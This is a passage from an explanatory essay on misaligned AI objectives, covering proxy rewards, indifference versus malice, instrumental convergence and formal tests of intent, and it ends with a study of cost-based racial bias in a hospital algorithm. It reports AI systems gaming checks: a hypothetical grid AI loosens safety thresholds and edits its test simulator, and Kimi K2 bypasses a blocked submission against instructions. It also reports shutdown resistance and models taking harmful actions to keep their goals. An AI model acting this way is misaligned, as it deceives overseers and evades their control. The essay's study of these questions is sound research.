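where w is the weight that it puts on a life. Each unit of power either makes 3 widgets at the factory or saves 1 life at the clinic. If the clinic gets c units, the score is 3(10 − c) + wc, which equals 30 − (3 − w)c. As with the clinic's megawatt, any weight below a threshold (here 3) leaves the clinic with nothing, whether the system is malicious (w = −1), indifferent (w = 0) or caring (w = +2).

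Now suppose the factory can use only 6 units. All three systems give it those 6, which make 18 widgets, and 4 units are left over. The caring system sends them to the clinic, which raises its score to 26. The malicious system leaves them unused, because saving 4 lives would lower its score to 14. The indifferent system scores 18 either way, so whether it powers the clinic depends on something outside the score, such as the order in which the program lists its options.

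The limit on the factory invalidates the third step of the proof of Theorem 1, because extra power no longer produces extra widgets.

In the final test, the system can cause the deaths of two patients. It loses 0.1 widget by doing so in one version and gains 0.1 widget in the other. The numbers in brackets are the resulting changes in the score.

| Situation | Malicious (w = −1) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Caring (w = +2) |
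|---|---|---|---|
| The factory can use all 10 units | The clinic gets nothing | The clinic gets nothing | The clinic gets nothing |
| The factory can use only 6 units | The clinic gets nothing | The clinic gets anything from 0 to 4 units | The clinic gets 4 units |
| Two deaths cost 0.1 widget | Causes the deaths (+1.9) | Does not (−0.1) | Does not (−4.1) |
| Two deaths gain 0.1 widget | Causes the deaths (+2.1) | Causes the deaths (+0.1) | Does not (−3.9) |

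Only the malicious system pays for the deaths. When the deaths bring in a tenth of a widget, the indifferent system causes them too.

The test's precision also depends on how many widgets are at stake. A system gives up 0.1 widget to cause two deaths only if w is below −0.05, and it turns down a gain of 0.1 widget to avoid them only if w is above +0.05. A mildly malicious system with w = −0.01 would therefore behave like the indifferent one in both versions. To detect it, we would have to reduce the number of widgets it must give up to, say, 0.01. A system that does give up 0.1 widget isn't necessarily malicious, because an indifferent system would do the same if the deaths helped it make more than 0.1 widget later, in which case they would be harm as a means.

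The surplus test is fragile for a similar reason. If sending power to the clinic caused even slight wear on the cables, and the score counted that wear, the indifferent system would always leave the clinic dark, just as the malicious one does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell face a related problem. Their robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and if we have to plan for that possibility, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

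They therefore also consider an "efficient" robot, which doesn't disturb an attribute unless this helps the proxy. An efficient indifferent scheduler with 4 spare units would leave them at the clinic if the clinic already had them. But it wouldn't connect a clinic that had no power, since that change wouldn't help the proxy either. An efficient system can thus seem considerate or cruel depending on how resources were allocated when it took over.

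### Proxies that mention everything

The caring system's score includes lives, but the clinic still gets nothing when the factory can use all the power. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies of this kind. A "tradeoff proxy" rises with every attribute that people value, but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would. Suppose the city thinks a life is worth 1,000 widgets. The city values both widgets and survivors, and more of either raises the system's score, but the city would send all 10 units to the clinic and the system sends all 10 to the factory.

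The theorem concerns the best available trade-offs, meaning states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the power example, making 30 widgets and saving nobody is one of these states, since saving anyone would mean making fewer widgets. When there are limits on how high and how low the attributes can go, some tradeoff proxy will, under strong enough optimisation, push people's utility down to a given low level or below exactly when at least one of these states is that bad for them.

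In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and the customers' satisfaction. It might still spend its whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, even though they are bad.

Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, so a system that optimises it, unlike a malicious one, never wastes anything that could do some good. However little weight the proxy gives to a life, the system sends the clinic any power the factory cannot use.

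### The atoms argument

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which would let it rearrange matter throughout the solar system. Such an AI could kill people it neither hates nor loves, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The power example supports the logic of this claim, since an indifferent system will let two people die for a tenth of a widget. It also supports a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. The system with w = +2 gives people some positive weight but still lets them all die when the factory can use the power, because only a weight above 3 would protect them.

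But the system in the example will take a resource from people only if it also has a use for more of it and gains more by taking it than it uses up in doing so. People's bodies are a poor source of atoms. Eight billion people at 50 kilograms each have a total mass of 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. A system that could collect atoms elsewhere with less effort would start there, and might never need ours. People are more likely to be harmed by losing things they depend on, such as farmland, fresh water, electricity and a tolerable climate, since an industry might need these long before it ran short of carbon.

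People can also defend themselves, which makes taking things from them less worthwhile. If taking the clinic's power started a fight that destroyed half the factory, an indifferent system would leave the clinic alone. Yudkowsky's scenario rules this out by making the AI too powerful for anyone to oppose. Someone who doubts that an AI could become that powerful can accept the whole argument about indifference and still reject the conclusion.

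### Do most goals favour acquiring resources?

The atoms argument is much more worrying if AI systems with very different goals would all seek the same resources. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong writes that any agent would generally benefit from accumulating power, becoming more intelligent and being able to cooperate with agents of similar ability. These are instrumental goals, meaning they help to achieve other goals. Armstrong compares them to John Rawls's "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want.

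The example with ten units of power shows why this is plausible. If the supply doubles to 20 units and the factory can use them all, the malicious, indifferent and caring systems each double their score to 60. All three therefore have a reason to acquire more power, and if a system does so, we can't tell from this how much weight it gives to people. If the factory can use only 6 units, an eleventh unit is useful only to the caring system, which could save another patient with it, so trying to get more resources needn't be a sign of bad intentions.

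Armstrong adds that an AI would stop accumulating resources if it found a better way to achieve its goals. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that whether resources acquire instrumental value depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI has to seek power.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines what an argument from these premises to a catastrophe would need. One premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. Another is that misaligned agents would probably pursue several values to the point where, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. The first premise is easy to accept if "misaligned" only means that an agent's goals differ from what its designers wanted, since some mismatch would not be surprising. But the paper argues that the second premise needs a much stronger sense of misalignment.

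A small change to the power example also shows that a mismatch in weights leads to disaster only if it changes the decision. Suppose the city wants a weight of 1,000 on each life and the system's weight is 4. The system is badly misaligned by the city's standard, yet it still sends all 10 units to the clinic, because 4 is more than 3.

Designers can also turn a means into an end by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching a terminal goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives M/20 for each step spent at an instrumental goal along the way. If pursuing the terminal goal took 1,000 steps each time, it would earn an average of M/1,000 per step, so the agent would do far better by staying at the instrumental goal forever. Similarly, a scheduler that earned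 a small bonus for every tonne of fuel in reserve might hoard fuel while the clinic had no power.

### Satiable goals and gains from trade

One objection to the claim that most goals favour acquiring resources is that many goals are satiable, meaning that limited resources are enough to achieve them fully. For example, an indifferent system that serves the factory that can use only 6 units has no reason to take the other 4 from anyone.

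Whether a system with a limited goal leaves resources for others depends on what it scores. Suppose that its score is the probability of delivering 18 good widgets. With 6 units of power, the probability is 99%, and the other 4 units could run a backup machine that raises it to 99.9%. The system will then take all 10 units, although nobody wants a nineteenth widget. To leave some power for others, it must also stop once its chance of success is good enough. Even then, it has no reason to protect what it leaves, and another system that can use more power might take it.

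The objection from trade is that people are often worth more alive to an indifferent system. Suppose that each patient the clinic saves goes back to work and makes 3.5 widgets. A unit of power then yields 3.5 widgets through the clinic and only 3 through the factory, so the indifferent system sends all 10 units to the clinic. The malicious system doesn't, because it subtracts 1 for each life saved, which lowers the clinic's value to 2.5 per unit. It gives up widgets so that people lose, like a spiteful player who rejects a profitable offer in the ultimatum game. An offer of trade can therefore distinguish indifference from malice even when power is scarce.

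This protection lasts only while supplying the clinic is the best way to get widgets. If someone invents a machine that makes 4 widgets from a unit of power, the indifferent system will stop supplying the clinic. Armstrong notes more generally in a footnote that an AI that is good at cooperating would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose. The economic argument that trade benefits both sides, even when one is better at producing everything, holds if each side keeps what it owns unless it agrees to sell. In this example the patients don't own the power, and a system that could take people's land would compare taking it with trading for it. So trade is a good reason to expect an indifferent system to spare people who are productive or hard to rob, but a poor reason to expect it to spare anyone else.

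### Random goals and reversed goals

An indifferent system has to be capable to do much of this harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare three ways in which an AI could fail to serve its designer:

- An AI that acts at random is usually harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network just falls over.
- A highly capable AI that pursues a random objective is likely to be catastrophic, because the states of the world that score highest may look nothing like the world we know.
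- A highly capable AI that pursues the exact opposite of the designer's objective will typically do far worse still.

The random objective represents indifference because it contains no information about what people want, while the reversed objective resembles malice. The difference between them also suggests a limit to Theorem 1, which assumes that making an attribute worse always frees resources. Keeping people alive in misery uses food and space. An indifferent system with another use for those resources would probably not use them to keep people miserable, but a system with a reversed objective might.

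Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed objective about outcomes takes a great deal of information about the designer's preferences. The amount grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as it becomes less likely that the AI can bring about any particular outcome, because the designer must then specify more alternatives. They estimate that for an AI that maintains power grid software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

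Their main proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But people's preferences have a lot of structure that a system could learn from examples, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

In the power-grid example, the objective rewards the AI for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI therefore loosens the thresholds, and it changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both scores look excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The AI isn't trying to cause a blackout, and a safer grid with the same number of outages would have scored equally well on its objective.

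A reversed objective can arise by accident, as it did when a bug flipped the sign of the reward in OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning language models. The human raters whose scores guided the training were told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

The model learned to produce exactly the text that people had rated worst because its reward contained accurate information about their preferences and the bug reversed its sign. A random reward would have been very unlikely to have this effect. A more accurate objective can therefore make a flipped sign more dangerous. For example, a scheduler with a weight of +1,000 on each life would give up almost anything else to protect the clinic, but if that weight were changed to −1,000, it would give up as many as 2,000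 widgets to bring about two deaths.

A flipped sign can also go unnoticed. If a bug changed the caring scheduler's weight from +2 to −2, the clinic would still get nothing on every day when the factory could use all 10 units. The operators would see no change until the first day with a surplus, when the clinic would get no power even though some was left over.

Armstrong argues that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal. He notes that random bugs can give an agent new goals, though they would probably also make it less intelligent. He adds that someone could build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, even after that agent has died. OpenAI's bug had a similar effect by accident, and it left the model's command of language intact.

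Some mistakes look like a reversed sign but are much more limited. Cross and colleagues describe a controller that sets two railway switches, each of which sends a train straight on or makes it turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value in the faulty controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
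| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The faulty controller's entries match people's preferences for three of the four settings, and its one wrong entry causes the crash. A controller with a flipped sign would also cause the crash. But if engineers disabled the crash setting, the faulty controller would send both trains straight on, as people want, whereas the flipped-sign controller would choose the worst remaining setting and make train 1 turn.

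## A test for whether an AI agent intended a harm

Disabling the crash setting is one way to find out what the railway controller is trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent using comparisons like this. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without water, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intends the growth. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. We can call this the guarantee test.

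### Bob's fire and the robot surgeon

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If a falling tree were going to wreck the car anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

In another of the paper's examples, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The surgery caused the death, but the robot didn't intend it, because withholding surgery would also have led to death and was a worse option for that reason. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended that, since there is no need to operate on somebody who will recover without surgery.

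The means to a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were sure to happen without the robot's effort, the robot could skip it, so the robot intends all of them.

Ward and colleagues make the definition precise with causal influence models, which are diagrams with nodes for the agent's decision, for events, and for utility, a measure of how good the result is for the agent. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the outcome to the utility. In Bob's diagram, such a chain passes through the insurance money, but no arrow leads onward from Alice's car. An inspector who finds no chain through an outcome can rule out intent, but finding one doesn't prove intent, because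 that also depends on the model's numerical values.

### Acting for several reasons

People often act for several reasons at once. In the paper's example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 7, so giving is worth 12 − 7 = 5. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth 4 and giving would still be worth 5, so she would still give. By the simple test, she therefore intended none of the three.

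Ward and colleagues therefore let us guarantee a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller subset is enough. Any two of the benefits are together worth 8, which is more than 5, but one alone is not enough. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but adding the newsletter to a pair changes nothing, so she doesn't intend it.

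A further refinement excludes harms that would have happened whatever the agent did. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine sails into the mines by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. Likewise, a scheduler doesn't intentionally cause deaths at a clinic that a storm has already cut off.

### The scheduler and the clinic

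We can apply the test to the power example, in which the score is widgets + w × lives saved. Suppose two units of power are keeping two patients alive at the clinic. The scheduler could instead use those units to make 6 widgets at the factory. The table gives the score of each option.

| What the scheduler does | Malicious (w = −1) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Caring (w = +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the power | 6 | 6 | 6 |
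| Leaves it | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaves it, but the patients die anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it, but the factory makes the 6 widgets anyway | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Leaves it, and both of these happen anyway | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three schedulers take the power. For the indifferent and caring schedulers, guaranteeing the widgets makes leaving the power as good as taking it, but guaranteeing the deaths doesn't. They therefore intend the widgets, and the deaths are a side effect. For the malicious scheduler, as for Alice with her donation, guaranteeing only one of the two outcomes isn't enough. Guaranteeing both raises the score for leaving the power to 6, so it intends both.

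The test doesn't distinguish malice from harm used as a means. A scheduler's score might count only the extra income from customers frightened by deaths at a clinic. If the patients were going to die anyway, the customers would pay anyway, and leaving the power on would score just as well as cutting it, so by the test this scheduler intends the deaths. A scheduler whose score counts only deaths also intends them, for the same reason.

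A second question that separates these two is whether the system would still do the harm if its other goals were already secure. Once the extra income is certain, the first scheduler gains nothing from cutting the clinic off, but the one that scores deaths still gains from it. Hiring the gravediggers to move a cemetery worked the same way. In the diagram, the first scheduler has arrows from deaths to income and from income to utility, so fixing the income breaks the chain. The other scheduler has an arrow directly from deaths to utility, which fixing the income doesn't affect.

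To secure the indifferent scheduler's goal, we have to hold total output fixed whatever it does. If we simply gave it 6 widgets, it would still take the clinic's power to make 6 more. We may also not know all of a system's goals. If a scheduler keeps cutting the clinic off after we have fixed its income, it may want the deaths for their own sake, or the fear may be useful to it in a way we haven't thought of. The evidence is clearer if the scheduler stops, since that indicates it had little or no interest in the deaths as such.

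### Which alternatives, and which variables?

Ward and colleagues adapted their test from a definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition first uses a similar guarantee to find the variables that the agent was trying to affect, such as whether a patient lives. The agent intends the values it most prefers for those variables, out of those it thinks possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

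Ward and colleagues object that an agent may not be able to influence the best possible outcome. Their example is a program that recommends videos and earns utility when the user keeps watching. The program would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, and not by watching the addictive videos it chose to keep them watching. The guarantee test gives the correct result, which is that the program intends the user to watch the videos and doesn't intend them to fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves noticed a related oddity, since we would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, not that they intend to.

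Two of their observations apply to both definitions. The first is that what an agent intends depends on which alternatives we compare its action with. In their example, somebody can either save George or save both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin a new pair of shoes. Each life is worth 10 to this person, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9, and saving the other two is worth 8.5. If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer intends to protect the shoes as well.

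The malicious scheduler can look innocent for the same reason. If the only alternative an auditor considers to taking the clinic's power is shutting down the whole grid, the patients die either way, and widget production alone explains the choice. The auditor has to include an option that spares the patients.

The result also depends on the choice of variables. In a version of the tram problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the five people survive only because the tram hits a man on the loop and stops. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they intend the death. This is the closeness problem from the debate over double effect, and the formal definition leaves it to the modeller to resolve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the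 single variable if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

### Near-certain side effects

The guarantee test treats Bob leniently, and it would do the same for someone who did much worse. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the people on board, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to him. The payout is worth 100 to him and an afternoon's shopping is worth 1. If he were sure of the payout, he would go shopping instead of planting the bomb and have 101, so under this definition he doesn't intend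 the deaths.

Ashton thinks a definition for algorithms should count such deaths as obliquely intended, as the law does. Otherwise, anyone could escape blame by saying the harm was only a side effect. This loophole would be especially serious for software, because a program that pursues only one result is more likely to commit a crime as a side effect than as its goal.

On Ashton's formal definition, an agent that directly intends one result also obliquely intends a different, harmful one if either of these probabilities, by the agent's own estimate, exceeds a threshold C close to 1:

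- P(harm, given the action)
- P(harm, given the action and that the agent achieves its aim)

The second condition is needed because the owner shouldn't be able to excuse himself by, for example, buying an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the first probability is at most 0.015. But he gets his money only if it explodes, and in that case the deaths are practically certain.

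An inspector can apply this definition without knowing the agent's weights. If a scheduler's log contains a forecast of a 99% chance of deaths at the clinic, that is enough to find oblique intent. Such a finding doesn't show indifference, because the caring scheduler, with its weight of +2, makes the same forecast and takes the same power. The definition does separate disregarded side effects from unrepresented harms, which the guarantee test treats alike. But a designer could avoid a finding of oblique intent by removing the forecast, though Ashton points out that courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

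Ashton's definition of direct intent is less satisfactory. It counts a result as an aim if the agent could foresee it and passed over an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this means the plane owner directly intended the deaths, since he could have gone shopping instead. All three schedulers would also have directly intended the deaths at the clinic, and oblique intent would cover little.

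An agent that forecast a 30% chance of deaths would meet neither condition for oblique intent. Taking that chance might still be reckless, but deciding whether it was requires an outside standard of acceptable risk, which has to vary with the harm. Ashton compares a 0.5% chance of breaking a window with a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents identifies recklessness as a recurring problem, and defines it as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which makes it harder to say what they foresaw.

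### Reading intent from behaviour

Investigators can rarely read an AI system's utilities from its code. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which investigators fix an outcome in the agent's surroundings and see whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition when the agent adapts optimally to any change and departs from its alternative course only if doing so is strictly better for it.

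The condition about strict gains matters in the clinic example. With output fixed at 6 widgets, the indifferent scheduler scores 6 whether or not it takes the power. If it happened to keep taking the power, we could mistake it for the malicious scheduler. The earlier test, in which causing the deaths reduces output by 0.1 widget, would distinguish them.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

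Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. To rule it out as one of several reasons, Ward and colleagues would have had to fix every relevant combination of outcomes. Twenty outcomes have more than a million combinations, and the researchers accept that checking them all is infeasible.

They also try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, using single conversations rather than measured rates:

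- A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. This suggests that it intended to get the user medical help.
- GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". It drops hints until the user says the word, and then stops. If the user says "apple" instead, it goes on hinting.
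- The instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steers the user towards "monkey" and then changes its hints, so it intended the means as well as the end.

A fourth conversation shows how the test can mislead. A user asks GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 does so. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was fixed regardless of what it did, so according to the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

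Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user mentioned C-4, or it may have known all along and the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In the first case it did not intend the user to learn how to make C-4, and in the second it may have done. The same problem would arise if a language model ran the power schedule. It might not consider the clinic's patients until told that they will die whatever it does.

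### What the agent believes and how well it adapts

Intent depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to murder his uncle when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death. To judge a machine in a similar position, we need to know what its model of the world contains, and some systems have no explicit model. Model-free reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent to repeat whatever has earned reward, without teaching it to predict what its actions will do.

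*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents might have intent in a legal sense. It defines intending a result as wanting it, believing that an act might bring it about, and acting because of that belief. A reward can stand in for the desire, and training makes acts that lead to the reward more likely, but the paper grants that the belief is harder to find. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but looks for intent in the design, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was built the way it is in order to cause that outcome. This helps with a simple program, whose designer had beliefs even if the program has none, but it helps less when training produces goals that the designer didn't choose.

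The behavioural test also fails for systems that don't adapt. A timer set to cut off the clinic at six o'clock every evening does so whatever outcome we guarantee, so the test detects no intent, even if the person who set the timer wanted the patients dead. Other systems might change their behaviour after an intervention for an irrelevant reason, such as an unfamiliar word in a prompt. Ward and colleagues therefore think the test is most appropriate for systems that behave like rational agents.

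Investigators must also be able to rerun the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) notes that this requires at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were, and that even these may not be enough if the AI was using live outside services. When one incident leaves the question open, similar scenarios may provide more evidence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, scores how much an agent influenced an event and how strongly its conduct points to intent. If the influence is too small or the intent score is in the middle, the method generates and analyses similar scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a set limit.

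### Measuring language models' motives

Researchers have recently run many more such experiments on language models. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

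Removing the ethical content alone reduced the rate to 35%, and no other single change had more than about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons were gone. This is a real case of the problem that Alice's donation illustrates, because an investigator who removed one reason at a time would have missed the effect of location.

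Removing a reason differs slightly from guaranteeing an outcome. For the guarantee test, Aditya and Gerson would have had to tell the model that the investors had already read the damaging file. If the model then stopped adding warnings, it had intended the investors to know. With either method, as they point out, it is hard to be sure what an edit to a prompt changes.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to preserve itself when it resisted being shut down in one setting. The resistance vanished when they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. A model trying to preserve itself would have had as much reason to resist as before.

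*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a less dramatic case, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit some code but old errors in the project blocked the submission. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work rather than simply misunderstanding. The researchers then let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had cheated. They conclude that the laziness was real but report no substantial evidence that the model knew it was defying the user. They add that it might have recognised the test. *Model Incrimination*, their 2026 conference paper, accepts that nobody has the true answer to check such conclusions against, and relies on agreement between independent experiments.

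Under one definition, an action is misaligned if the system knew it went against the user's wishes and took it anyway. This separates knowing harm from mistakes, but a system that disregards people and one that hates them could both meet the definition.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to measuring the weight a model gives to a harm. They study harm as a means, where a model can keep a goal only by doing something harmful. They first scored goals for importance and harms for severity by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare goals with each other and harms with each other. They then paired goals with harms, asked the model to choose between two answers and recorded the probability of each. Combined additively, the two scores explained more than half of the variation in pairs they had held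 back. The model was more likely to choose the harmful answer when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe.

If the model had been indifferent to the harms, their severity would have made no difference to its answers. These answers therefore count against indifference, though the model might be responding to a trained aversion to certain acts and not to the welfare of any victim. Jaipersaud and Creager also show that a low rate of harm can be misleading. The rate is the share of runs in which the model settles the conflict, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it chooses harm. A model that settles the conflict in only a tenth of its runs, and chooses harm in half of those, would have a rate of 5%. In their simulated workplaces, low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, and less from refusals.

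Asking a model what it intends is easier but less informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asks models what they would prefer when their actions might cause harm as a side effect. The bad answer is to accept or increase the harm if it serves their goals, but a model that disregards side effects and one that uses harm as a means could both give that answer. Asking models what would change their behaviour may be more promising. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would make them act differently, and the skill carried over to new settings. Training them to explain their behaviour gave mixed results.

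## A health-care algorithm that used cost to measure need

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their own doctors. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care they would need.

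Outside researchers usually have to guess how commercial software works from what it does. Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the disparity to its cause.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically picked out patients for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

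At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The researchers simulated who would have qualified without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

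The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients distrust the health system, a distrust that some studies trace partly to the revelations about Tuskegee. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same four illnesses, but the white patient will cost $10,000 next year and the Black patient $8,200. A program that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the white patient higher, although their needs are the same.

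The forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the forecasts with the bills would have found almost nothing wrong.

Leaving race out of the data did not prevent this. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and note that other data can reflect the effects of past discrimination. Here, the costs that the program predicted also reflected those effects, so removing more inputs would not have solved the problem.

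### Changing the label

The label is the quantity a learning program is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each program put in the top 3%.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
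| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label differed, so it explains why the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The table also shows that a program predicting illness finds fewer of the most expensive patients, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the scheme to save money.

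Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same score would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### From an unnoticed harm to a known one

Nothing in the program represented a patient's need, or the harm to someone who needs help and doesn't get it. The program received information about illness in the form of diagnosis codes, but used it only to predict cost. Because sick people usually cost more, the program still selected many of them, and patients' health did not fall to its lowest possible level the way an omitted attribute does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

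The cost figures are also evidence that the program did not penalise Black patients for being Black. If it had scored them below their expected cost, their costs would have been much higher than those of white patients with the same score. They were only about 3% higher at the median and 4% higher in the top 5% of scores.

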